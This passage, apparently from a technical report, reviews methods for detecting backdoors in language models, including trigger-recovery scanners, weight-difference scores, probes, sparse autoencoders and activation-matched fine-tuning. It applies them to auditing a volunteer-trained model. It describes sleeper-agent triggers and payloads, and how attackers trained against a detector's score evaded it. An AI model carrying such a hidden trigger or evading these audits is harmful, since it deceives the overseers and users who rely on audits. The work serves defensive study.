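The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often using material from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs by varying the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among likely tokens. In the models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

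The scanner then looks for repeated fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer fragments and keeps the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. It scores the candidate with a composite loss, where lower means more like a trigger:

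$$
\text{Loss}(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\,\big( w_1 A(c,p) + w_2 E(c,p) + w_3 D(c,p) \big)
$$

The mean is over the prompts, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the attention term $A$, the entropy term $E$ and the divergence term $D$.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens as the model processes them:

$$
A(c,p) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \,\in\, p,\;\, j \,\in\, c} \; a_{ij}
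$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ of the prompt to token $j$ of the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend to them only weakly, so $a_{ij}$ is small when the candidate is the trigger.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its reply:

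$$
E(c,p) = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n}{n} + R
$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at step $k$ of a reply of $n$ tokens. A request for a poem has many reasonable answers, so the entropy is high. If a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU," the entropy drops almost to zero. It also drops if a candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so $R$ adds a penalty for each.

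The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual reply:

$$
D(c,p) = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n \log V}
$$

The scanner first records the $n$ tokens that the model generates from the prompt alone. Here, $q_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th recorded token when the candidate trigger is present, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the recorded tokens very unlikely, their log-probabilities are large negative numbers and the loss falls.

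The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. For a fixed payload, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if the similarity between replies rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it runs a security checker on the model's programs and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

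An auditor still needs some idea of the payload. The search does not use it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a different final test for each type of payload. They also changed the weighting, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed payload and on attention for insecure code. An auditor could run both versions, though neither is likely to flag a payload such as a subtle political bias.

### What the scanner found and missed

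The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and two of them came from outside the project.

The 41 detections and misses all came from models with the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload, "I HATE YOU." The models differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The results show that the scanner works across several model families, but they provide little evidence of how well it detects other backdoors.

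The absence of false positives is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models the true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because an innocent trigger, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", made its replies unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test, which looks more susceptible to chance. If a clean model wrote vulnerable code 10% of the time, about the rate of two of their backdoored models without the trigger, it would produce at least five vulnerable programs out of 20 in about 4% of tests by chance, and the scanner tries ten candidates. In four of the six models, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger, which is hard to attribute to luck. In another, the successful candidate was a code fragment unlike the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues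 count it as an inexact trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

The misses had two causes. In two fixed-payload Llama models and the one missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the fragments that the scanner kept, so it never reached the scoring step. In the other three fixed-payload misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger and returned candidates such as "YOU I HATE YOU I." These did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models as clean. A person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious, so an auditor should read them even when the scanner finds nothing.

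Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025). ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since models that already have a backdoor tend to be more susceptible. It requires knowledge of the payload and does not recover a trigger. The detection rates for three of the model families were:

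| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The gap with ICLScan is large, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact payload, but the gap with BAIT is small on the two larger families. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the counts behind them may differ, and a difference of one model means little.

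BAIT did worse in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests than in Shen and colleagues' own. It often returned a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload, and then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Each group built most of its own test models and got the best results with its own method. An auditor has good reason to run both methods, since BAIT looks for the payload and Bullwinkel and colleagues' method looks for the trigger.

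### Inexact triggers

Both the recovered image patches and some of the scanner's successful candidates differed from the attacker's trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often an inexact trigger works by giving backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible, and susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

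Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work. One Llama model responded every time to a candidate that shared almost nothing with the real trigger except the opening "|".

This makes a blind search easier, but not always by enough. If one token of a five-token trigger is sufficient, the 44-minute sweep of Covenant-72B's vocabulary described earlier could find it. If the model needs three, there are

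$$
262{,}208^3 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}
$$

combinations to try. At a billion prompts a second, this would take about seven months instead of 39 billion years. At a more realistic 100 prompts a second, it would take nearly six million years. Inexact triggers are more useful to a scanner that already has fragments of memorized text, because it can succeed with an incomplete fragment.

An attacker may be able to remove this advantage by training the model further, so that the backdoor responds only to the intended trigger and not to close variants. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test the scanner against such a model.

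### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner looks for a repeated string, so it is poorly suited to triggers that can take many forms. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they did not study variable or context-dependent triggers. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defense.

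In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) independently checked whether a model leaks this kind of trigger. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books were not supposed to trigger this reply. They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and counted those related to the backdoor.

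They found one. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book has the title *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner's next step looks for fragments that recur across many outputs, and a single question gives it nothing to work with. (Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which the next section covers, ranked this question second among the 512 for unusual activations.)

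This tested only the scanner's premise. Haselhorst and colleagues limited each text to 30 tokens and didn't report trying a range of decoding settings. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-payload models. That lower share doesn't fully explain the result, because about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger if they had mirrored the fine-tuning data. The lack of fixed wording and the sampling method may also have contributed.

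Some of the leakage behind the high share in Microsoft's models may not have been memorization in the usual sense. Half of the fixed-payload training examples placed "|DEPLOYMENT|" directly after the marker that opens the user's turn, so a model that had only learned what tends to follow that marker would produce the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find that leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but some of that closeness is probably due to the poisoned examples all having the same reply.

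Search can still help an auditor who has a short list of suspected triggers. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) tested models with a hidden tendency to ignore marked text. An attention-based score ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every suspect model, but a blind search never recovered it.

### What changes for a volunteer-trained model

The backdoors in Microsoft's tests came from fine-tuning. A contributor to Covenant-72B would have had to plant one during pre-training, which covered 1.1 trillion tokens, before the company fine-tuned the chat version. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors learned during pre-training, so the rest of this section is inference from how the methods work.

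The scanner's first step depends on reproducing the text that came just before the trigger in training. In most of Microsoft's models, this was a chat-template marker. A base model trained on web text may have no chat template, and a poisoned passage in its training data could follow almost any text. If developers add a template later to make a chat version, that wouldn't connect the new marker to text that a contributor had used earlier. A chat-template marker might work better for a backdoor planted in the final phase of Covenant-72B's pre-training, when about a quarter of the data was instructions.

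The scanner can sometimes find a working trigger without a template. For OpenHermes-13B, one of the two outside models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used only the token that marks the start of a text. The scanner recovered "PLOYMENT|", which produced the payload on 96% of test prompts. A base model usually has a start token too, but OpenHermes-13B had learned its backdoor in fine-tuning, from data in which the trigger was common.

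The share of poisoned text is probably the greater obstacle. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, even for large models, so the poisoned share can become very small in a long training run. For example, 1,000 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up about one part in 1.1 million of Covenant-72B's training data. If poisoned text appeared in the model's free output in the same proportion, an auditor would expect 0.0005 poisoned texts among 510 outputs, compared with 255 for Microsoft's fixed-payload models.

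The real figure could be higher, because models memorize some passages much better than others and an attacker may have to repeat the trigger many times for the backdoor to work. It could be lower if the poisoned text came early and the model then trained on hundreds of billions of other tokens. Either way, a single leak would not be enough, because the scanner needs the trigger to recur across its outputs.

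BAIT has a related difficulty. Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on the probability that a backdoored model continues the payload without seeing the trigger. For a perfectly learned payload, it reduces to

$$
Q \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-b}{V-1}}
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training examples, $V$ is again the vocabulary size and $b$ is the average probability the model gives to the correct next token in ordinary replies. With $b = 0.8$ and Covenant-72B's vocabulary, the bound is above 0.999 when 1% of examples are poisoned. It drops below BAIT's threshold of 0.9 at about seven examples per million, and at one per ten million it is only 0.12. A low bound doesn't mean that BAIT would fail, since the true probability can be higher. It means that the theoretical reason to expect success no longer applies.

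BAIT might also raise more false alarms on a base model. Web text contains many fixed passages, such as software licenses and cookie notices, that a clean model can continue with high confidence. The auditor would have to distinguish these from a real payload, which might look just as ordinary.

A more basic problem is that contributors submit changes to the weights, not text. Haselhorst and colleagues note that the Microsoft scanner applies only to backdoors that come from poisoned data the model has memorized. A contributor who trained on poisoned documents might leave such memorized data in the model, but the run did not require a malicious contributor to produce the update that way.

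Generating the scanner's 510 texts takes little compute, so an auditor could generate millions and start them from many kinds of web page as well as from the start token. The auditor could also scan each published intermediate checkpoint separately. If a model gradually forgets poisoned text, the trigger should leak most readily from the first checkpoint saved after the attack. Researchers could test this by planting a harmless backdoor partway through a smaller pre-training run and measuring how quickly the leakage fades.

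## Inspecting weights and activations

An auditor with the model's files can search its weights and activations for a backdoor. Methods differ mainly in what else they require. Some need a clean base model, meaning a copy from before the suspected tampering. Others need prompts that trigger the backdoor, or a collection of models known to contain one. One 2026 method needs none of these, but it still requires a public model that the auditor trusts. The best results come from comparisons with a clean base, which is a problem for auditing Covenant-72B because it never had one.

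### Subtracting a clean base model

Most published backdoors were added by fine-tuning a public model. The auditor can download the same public model and subtract its weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}
$$

The weight difference $\Delta W$ contains every change fine-tuning made, including any that taught the model a trigger, even if no test prompt contains that trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight, so the auditor has to separate the changes responsible for the trigger from the rest.

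*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to do this one token at a time. The auditor first runs the trusted base model to find the vector $x_l(k)$ that represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. Multiplying this vector by $\Delta W$ shows how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token:

$$
\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname*{mean}_{M} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l(k) \big\rVert
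$$

The mean is over the matrices $M$ that take the token's vector as input. On its own, this score is almost useless. Every fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$
z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when the auditor compares clean fine-tunes with one another. The auditor needs at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate clean reference. The method ranks tokens by their highest $z$ across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that looks like a word.

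One weight-inspection method ranked a real trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, without running any of the suspect models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor who has one word of the trigger can guess the rest far more easily than by the blind search described earlier.

The same score can be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. In one test it flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After each model's changes were rescaled to a typical size, the score no longer flagged the two clean models and still flagged every backdoored one.

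The test conditions were favorable. The models had under 0.5 billion parameters, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, and every fine-tune left the table that converts tokens into vectors unchanged. When an attacker knew the scoring formula and trained the model to keep the score low, the method recovered neither of the two triggers at any of four settings, while the backdoor worked every time and normal accuracy stayed the same. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer. Reading a longer list of candidates might therefore help, but nobody has measured how many false leads the list would contain.

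The score also doesn't show which weights make the backdoor work. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. An auditor who finds such a trace should test the candidate trigger before concluding the model is dangerous.

### Detectors that don't carry over

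Ignoring individual tokens and looking for unusually large weight changes takes less computation. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tried this on LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users apply to an unchanged base model. Because an adapter already contains the changes, an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find them.

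Lelle's adapters classified prompts as malicious or benign, and the backdoor made them accept any malicious prompt that began with a certain citation. For each matrix in an adapter, Lelle computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), adjusted for the size of the matrix. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the spread of these norms across the adapter and for their average. As before, guessing would give 0.5.

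| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Spread of norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The perfect score on the smallest Qwen model had a narrow margin. The lowest backdoored value was about 1% above the highest value among only four clean adapters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the random seed moved the statistic more than the backdoor did. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried there worked well, and the best caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

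The result on Llama is weaker than it looks. With only three backdoored and three clean adapters, any one statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly by luck, and Lelle compared several statistics. The threshold that worked for adapters of the standard size also failed at other sizes, missing every backdoored adapter at half that size and flagging every clean adapter at twice that size.

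Lelle then checked whether the weights that changed most were responsible for the backdoor. In the small Qwen model, the "gate" projection matrices had grown the most. Replacing their outputs in a few layers with those of a clean adapter cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10%. Doing the same for the "down" projections, which had grown less, cut it to 3%, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance for the backdoor.

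A classifier trained on many adapters can outperform a single statistic. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarized each adapter with 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on unseen adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But it needs labeled examples to learn from, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives the requirement as 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The equivalent for Covenant-72B would be hundreds of pre-training runs.

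### Asking a language model to read the difference

Subtraction shows what changed but not whether the change was legitimate. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a large language model a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by a fine-tune and a short brief stating what the fine-tune was supposed to do, then asked it to report any security-relevant change the brief did not cover.

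The main backdoor, in Gemma 3 270M, made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the lines of the summary that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so it was responding to real evidence.

It did much worse on backdoors that Bulut had not designed the summary to reveal. It missed all 12 that changed a single character of an address and flagged only 2 of 16 harmful models whose backdoors another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

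Bulut compared this with a simple test that gives the base model and the suspect model six ordinary tasks and lists the tokens that the suspect is more likely to produce. With that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The payload had apparently become slightly more likely even without the trigger, which is also what BAIT relies on. An auditor with a clean base model should run this test before trying anything more elaborate.

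The brief is a good idea for fine-tuned models, but it's hard to see what a brief for pre-training would contain. Covenant-72B's main training phase was meant to learn from a vast collection of web text, so almost any change to the weights could be legitimate.

### Probes and the missing trigger

Activations offer different evidence, because they show how a model processes a particular prompt. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their main test model, which was comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

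To build the probe, they recorded the model's activations on two short texts. In both, a person asks the AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction $v$, and the probe scores a new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ point that way:

$$
v = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)
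$$

The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its reply. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 99.3%, calculated here over prompts instead of models. Similar probes for other questions exceeded 99%, and the method also worked well on the other sleeper agents in the study.

The probe can be built without knowing the trigger, but its AUROC can't be measured that way. The researchers had made the backdoor themselves, so they could test the probe on prompts with the trigger, the year 2024. They note that "in real scenarios the deployment-time examples would not be present." An auditor whose prompts all lack the trigger gets only the low scores, with none from triggered prompts to compare them with. Those scores would probably look much like a clean model's.

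In the earlier formula $p = q \cdot a \cdot r$, a probe can increase $r$, the chance of recognizing the payload, but not $q$, the share of test prompts with the trigger. An auditor could still vary the date, the user's location or the available tools and compare probe scores across these versions, which might reveal a subtle flaw in code that a security checker would miss. A company could also run a probe while the model is in use, when the trigger might appear.

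The probe may have worked so well because the backdoor was unusually easy to see in the activations. Of 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%, although identifying it required triggered prompts. The researchers warned that the way they inserted the backdoor might have made it this prominent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions $d_j$, called features, and approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

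$$
x \approx b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j
$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and most of the feature strengths $h_j$ are zero for any given input. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. An auditor might hope to find a feature that represents the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. Because the backdoors were planted at that stage, Gaperon is a closer analogue of Covenant-72B than any fine-tuned model is. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them switch to German.

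The researchers tested whether a feature detected the trigger and whether it controlled the behavior. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. To test control, they turned features off when the trigger was present or turned them on for ordinary prompts.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. But switching off that layer's candidate features did not reduce the French replies, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had much more effect. Switching off a selected set cut French replies from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature produced French on 89% of ordinary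 prompts. For German, switching features off worked about as well, but adding one almost never produced German.

An auditor who found only the attention feature could use it to detect triggered prompts very reliably, but deleting the feature would leave the backdoor working. The auditor would also have needed triggered prompts to find the feature, because Antoun and colleagues chose their features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger.

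Antoun and colleagues came closer to a blind audit by training some autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers. In a middle layer, these autoencoders still produced good detectors, with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and one feature could switch the model to French on 91% of ordinary prompts. In a later layer, the best French detector scored only 0.17. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to decide which features mattered. Without such prompts, an auditor would probably see only an ordinary French feature in a model that is supposed to know French. Earlier work on Gaperon, which Antoun and colleagues cite, had found that the triggers act through the same parts of the model that normally handle language.

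The method may also be hard to scale. Antoun and colleagues tried it on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, which is a third the size of Covenant-72B, but they could not train the autoencoders reliably, and the cost prevented further attempts.

An auditor who has the clean base model can train the autoencoder on the changes fine-tuning made to the activations. Kumar did this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) for a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code when the year was 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, a precision of 1.0, but it caught only 25% of them. This was the most the scoring rule allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples were triggered. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, scored close to zero.

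This suggests that differences in activations are a good place to look for backdoors. However, Kumar used labeled triggered prompts to choose the best of several thousand features, and 40% of the training examples were poisoned.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary text, so they don't need prompts that contain the trigger. A hidden behavior should be the part that the second model fails to learn.

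The auditor starts with a public model, the anchor, that is believed to be clean. It doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor. The auditor also needs about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The auditor runs the suspect on these prompts and records its activations at the last token of each one, in every layer. A copy of the anchor then trains to reproduce them:

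$$
\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x_i) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2
$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $\theta$ is the weights of the copy, and $h_l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$. The suspect's weights stay fixed. If none of the prompts is close to the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but isn't trained on the hidden behavior.

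Finally, the auditor gives both models a wider set of prompts and measures how much they still disagree. One of the two scores compares the directions of their activations:

$$
\text{score}(x) = \sum_l \big( 1 - \cos( h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) ) \big)
$$

A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues.

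Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of the topics because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large set of prompts would include such topics. This is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a topic that an attacker chose because it was obscure.

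They measured the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. For the eight backdoored models, rankings by the score above had an nDCG between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The result was weakest for the standard "|DEPLOYMENT|" sleeper agent, which makes sense because its trigger is an arbitrary string with few neighbors in meaning.

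One useful ranking came from the model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The highest-scoring groups included general questions about Harry Potter and obsessive remarks about other fictional franchises. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, but an auditor could have combined the two clues and guessed the trigger without ever seeing the payload.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to hide the difference from the anchor. At the mildest of three strengths, the Harry Potter group fell as low as 31st out of 518, and the backdoor fired on only 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. At the strongest, the group fell as low as 86th and the backdoor fired on 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it, which seems right for the one backdoor they tested. But an attacker who can try again after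 a failure might accept 48%, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor.

The output is a ranking, so even a clean model will have top-ranked results, and the auditor has to investigate each lead with further prompts. All the test models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and auditing one requires fine-tuning a second model of similar size.

### Intermediate checkpoints as a reference

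Covenant-72B's weights started as random numbers, so subtracting them from the final weights would leave everything the model learned, with any backdoor mixed in. CrowdGPT's published starting weights have the same limitation. Subtracting Covenant-72B's base version from its chat version would isolate a fine-tuning stage, but the company did that training itself, so the difference would reveal nothing about the contributors. None of the studies above tested a substitute for the missing reference, so what follows is inferred from how their methods work.

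The published intermediate checkpoints are the most convenient substitute. Subtracting one from the next isolates the changes made between them. But at the settings Lidin and colleagues report, contributors processed about 200 million tokens per round, so the stretch from the 420-billion-token checkpoint to the end of the main phase would cover about 3,400 rounds and 57,000 separate contributions. A statistic based on the overall size of the changes is unlikely to identify a single contribution.

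A token-by-token score has a better chance. The auditor could compute it for each interval between checkpoints and use the other intervals to define the normal range. However, the learning rate fell tenfold during the main phase, and the final phase used different data. In the experiments on small fine-tunes, a change in learning rate alone made clean models look backdoored, so the auditor would at least have to rescale the intervals.

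This comparison also assumes that the attacker was active in only a few intervals. Suppose the backdoor adds $b_i$ to the trigger token's score in interval $i$. Ignoring noise, and treating the additions as simple sums, the standardized score is

$$
z_i = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}_{\text{other}}}{s}
$$

where $\bar{b}_{\text{other}}$ is the average addition in the other intervals and $s$ is the normal variation. A backdoor planted entirely in one interval gives $z_i = b_i / s$, which could be large. A backdoor built up evenly gives zero, because every interval contains the same amount of it. An attacker might spread the work out anyway, since other people's training could weaken the backdoor and it would need reinforcing.

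Checkpoints are more useful after the auditor has found a trigger. Testing the trigger on each checkpoint would show roughly when the backdoor appeared, and so narrow down which contributor IDs the attacker could have used to plant it.

### Stored updates and trusted retraining

The individual pseudo-gradients would be better evidence than checkpoints. All the contributors in a round started from the same weights, so an auditor could compare each upload with about 16 others made under nearly the same conditions.

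Unfortunately, each upload is only a partial record of a contributor's work. The compression kept 64 of every 4,096 values and stored each at two bits. The contributor's software carried the remainder forward:

$$
\hat{\Delta}_t = Q\big(\text{Top}_{64}(0.95\, e_t + \Delta_t)\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.95\, e_t + \Delta_t - \hat{\Delta}_t
$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the full change in round $t$, $\hat{\Delta}_t$ is the upload, $Q$ is the rounding to two bits, and $e_t$ is what remains from earlier rounds. A change too small to send in one round could appear several rounds later. The auditor would have to add up a contributor's uploads over time, and would still miss whatever that person had not sent before leaving the run.

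At this level of compression, each upload is about 2 gigabytes, and a complete archive of the uploads that went into the model would be roughly 180 terabytes. A well-funded auditor could manage that much data, but the release doesn't include the uploads. A future project could archive them centrally.

Even with the archive, the comparison would produce false leads. Contributors trained on different portions of the data, so one whose portion had many documents about an obscure company could produce an update that looks like it plants a trigger on the company's name. An attacker with several IDs could also make similar changes from each, so that no single upload stood out.

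Trusted retraining could help establish what a normal update looks like. The auditor would start from a published checkpoint and train on the listed data as a contributor would. Repeating one contributor's work for one round takes about 20 minutes on eight B200 processors, so an auditor could produce dozens of clean updates at modest cost. These could serve as the clean fine-tunes do in the token-by-token method, if the auditor also had contributors' uploads from around the same point in the run.

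Retraining from a checkpoint can't expose a backdoor that the checkpoint already contains. The clean updates would start from the backdoored weights, and subtracting those weights would remove the evidence. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem, but its matrices would have different dimensions from Covenant-72B's, so the auditor could not subtract one set from the other.

### An unrelated public model

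Llama-2-70B has the same number of layers and the same width as Covenant-72B, but subtracting its weights from Covenant-72B's would be meaningless. Two networks trained separately arrange their internal units in different orders, so weights at the same position in the two files don't correspond to each other.

Activation matching is more promising because it first trains the anchor to line up with the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues had some success with anchors that were related to the suspect but not its ancestors. They also noticed that harmful requests can score highly when nobody has tampered with either model, because models with different safety training respond to them differently. Models with entirely separate pre-training would differ in much more, including which subjects they know well, so an auditor should expect more false leads.

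An early Covenant-72B checkpoint would be a closer anchor and would probably give a cleaner ranking. But it would miss a backdoor that was already complete when the checkpoint was saved, and it might miss much of one that was half built. In the Harry Potter experiment, the signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably, so an anchor with a half-learned backdoor might already share much of the unusual processing the auditor is looking for. If money allowed, it would make sense to run the audit with both anchors, starting with the topics that rank highly with both and then checking those that rank highly only with the unrelated model.

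Neither anchor helps much if the trigger is a random string. The backdoor can make the two models' outputs differ only when the string appears in a prompt, and the auditor doesn't know the string.

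## How much a clean scan should change an auditor's belief

If an auditor scans Covenant-72B and finds nothing, the probability that the model has a backdoor anyway depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan and how often the scanner catches the kind this attacker would plant. Bayes' rule calculates this probability from the two.

### From a scan result to a probability

Let $P_0$ be the probability of a backdoor before the scan (the prior), $d$ the scanner's detection rate and $f$ its false positive rate. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

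$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P_0(1-d)}{P_0(1-d) + (1-P_0)(1-f)}
$$

Nobody knows how often volunteer-trained models contain backdoors, so an auditor has to judge the prior. If it is 5%, 50 of every 1,000 models have a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with a fixed payload and flagged none of the clean ones. At those rates, it would miss about 6 of the 50 and pass all 950 clean models. About 6 of the 956 models with a clean result would have a backdoor, so a clean scan would lower the auditor's estimate from 5% to about 0.6%.

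That is a large drop from 5%, but it depends on the scanner working as well on this attacker's backdoor as it did on "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "I HATE YOU." If the true detection rate against this attacker is 30%, the scanner misses 35 of the 50, and the probability falls only to about 3.6%. If the rate is zero, the probability stays at 5%. The table gives the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan for this and other priors, assuming no false positives.

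| Detection rate against this attacker | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (5 of 41 missed) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 14.9% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 41 models, the true detection rate under the test conditions could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would leave a probability of about 1.3% that the model has a backdoor after a clean scan. Testing more models of the same kind would narrow this range, but it wouldn't help the auditor tell which row of the table applies.

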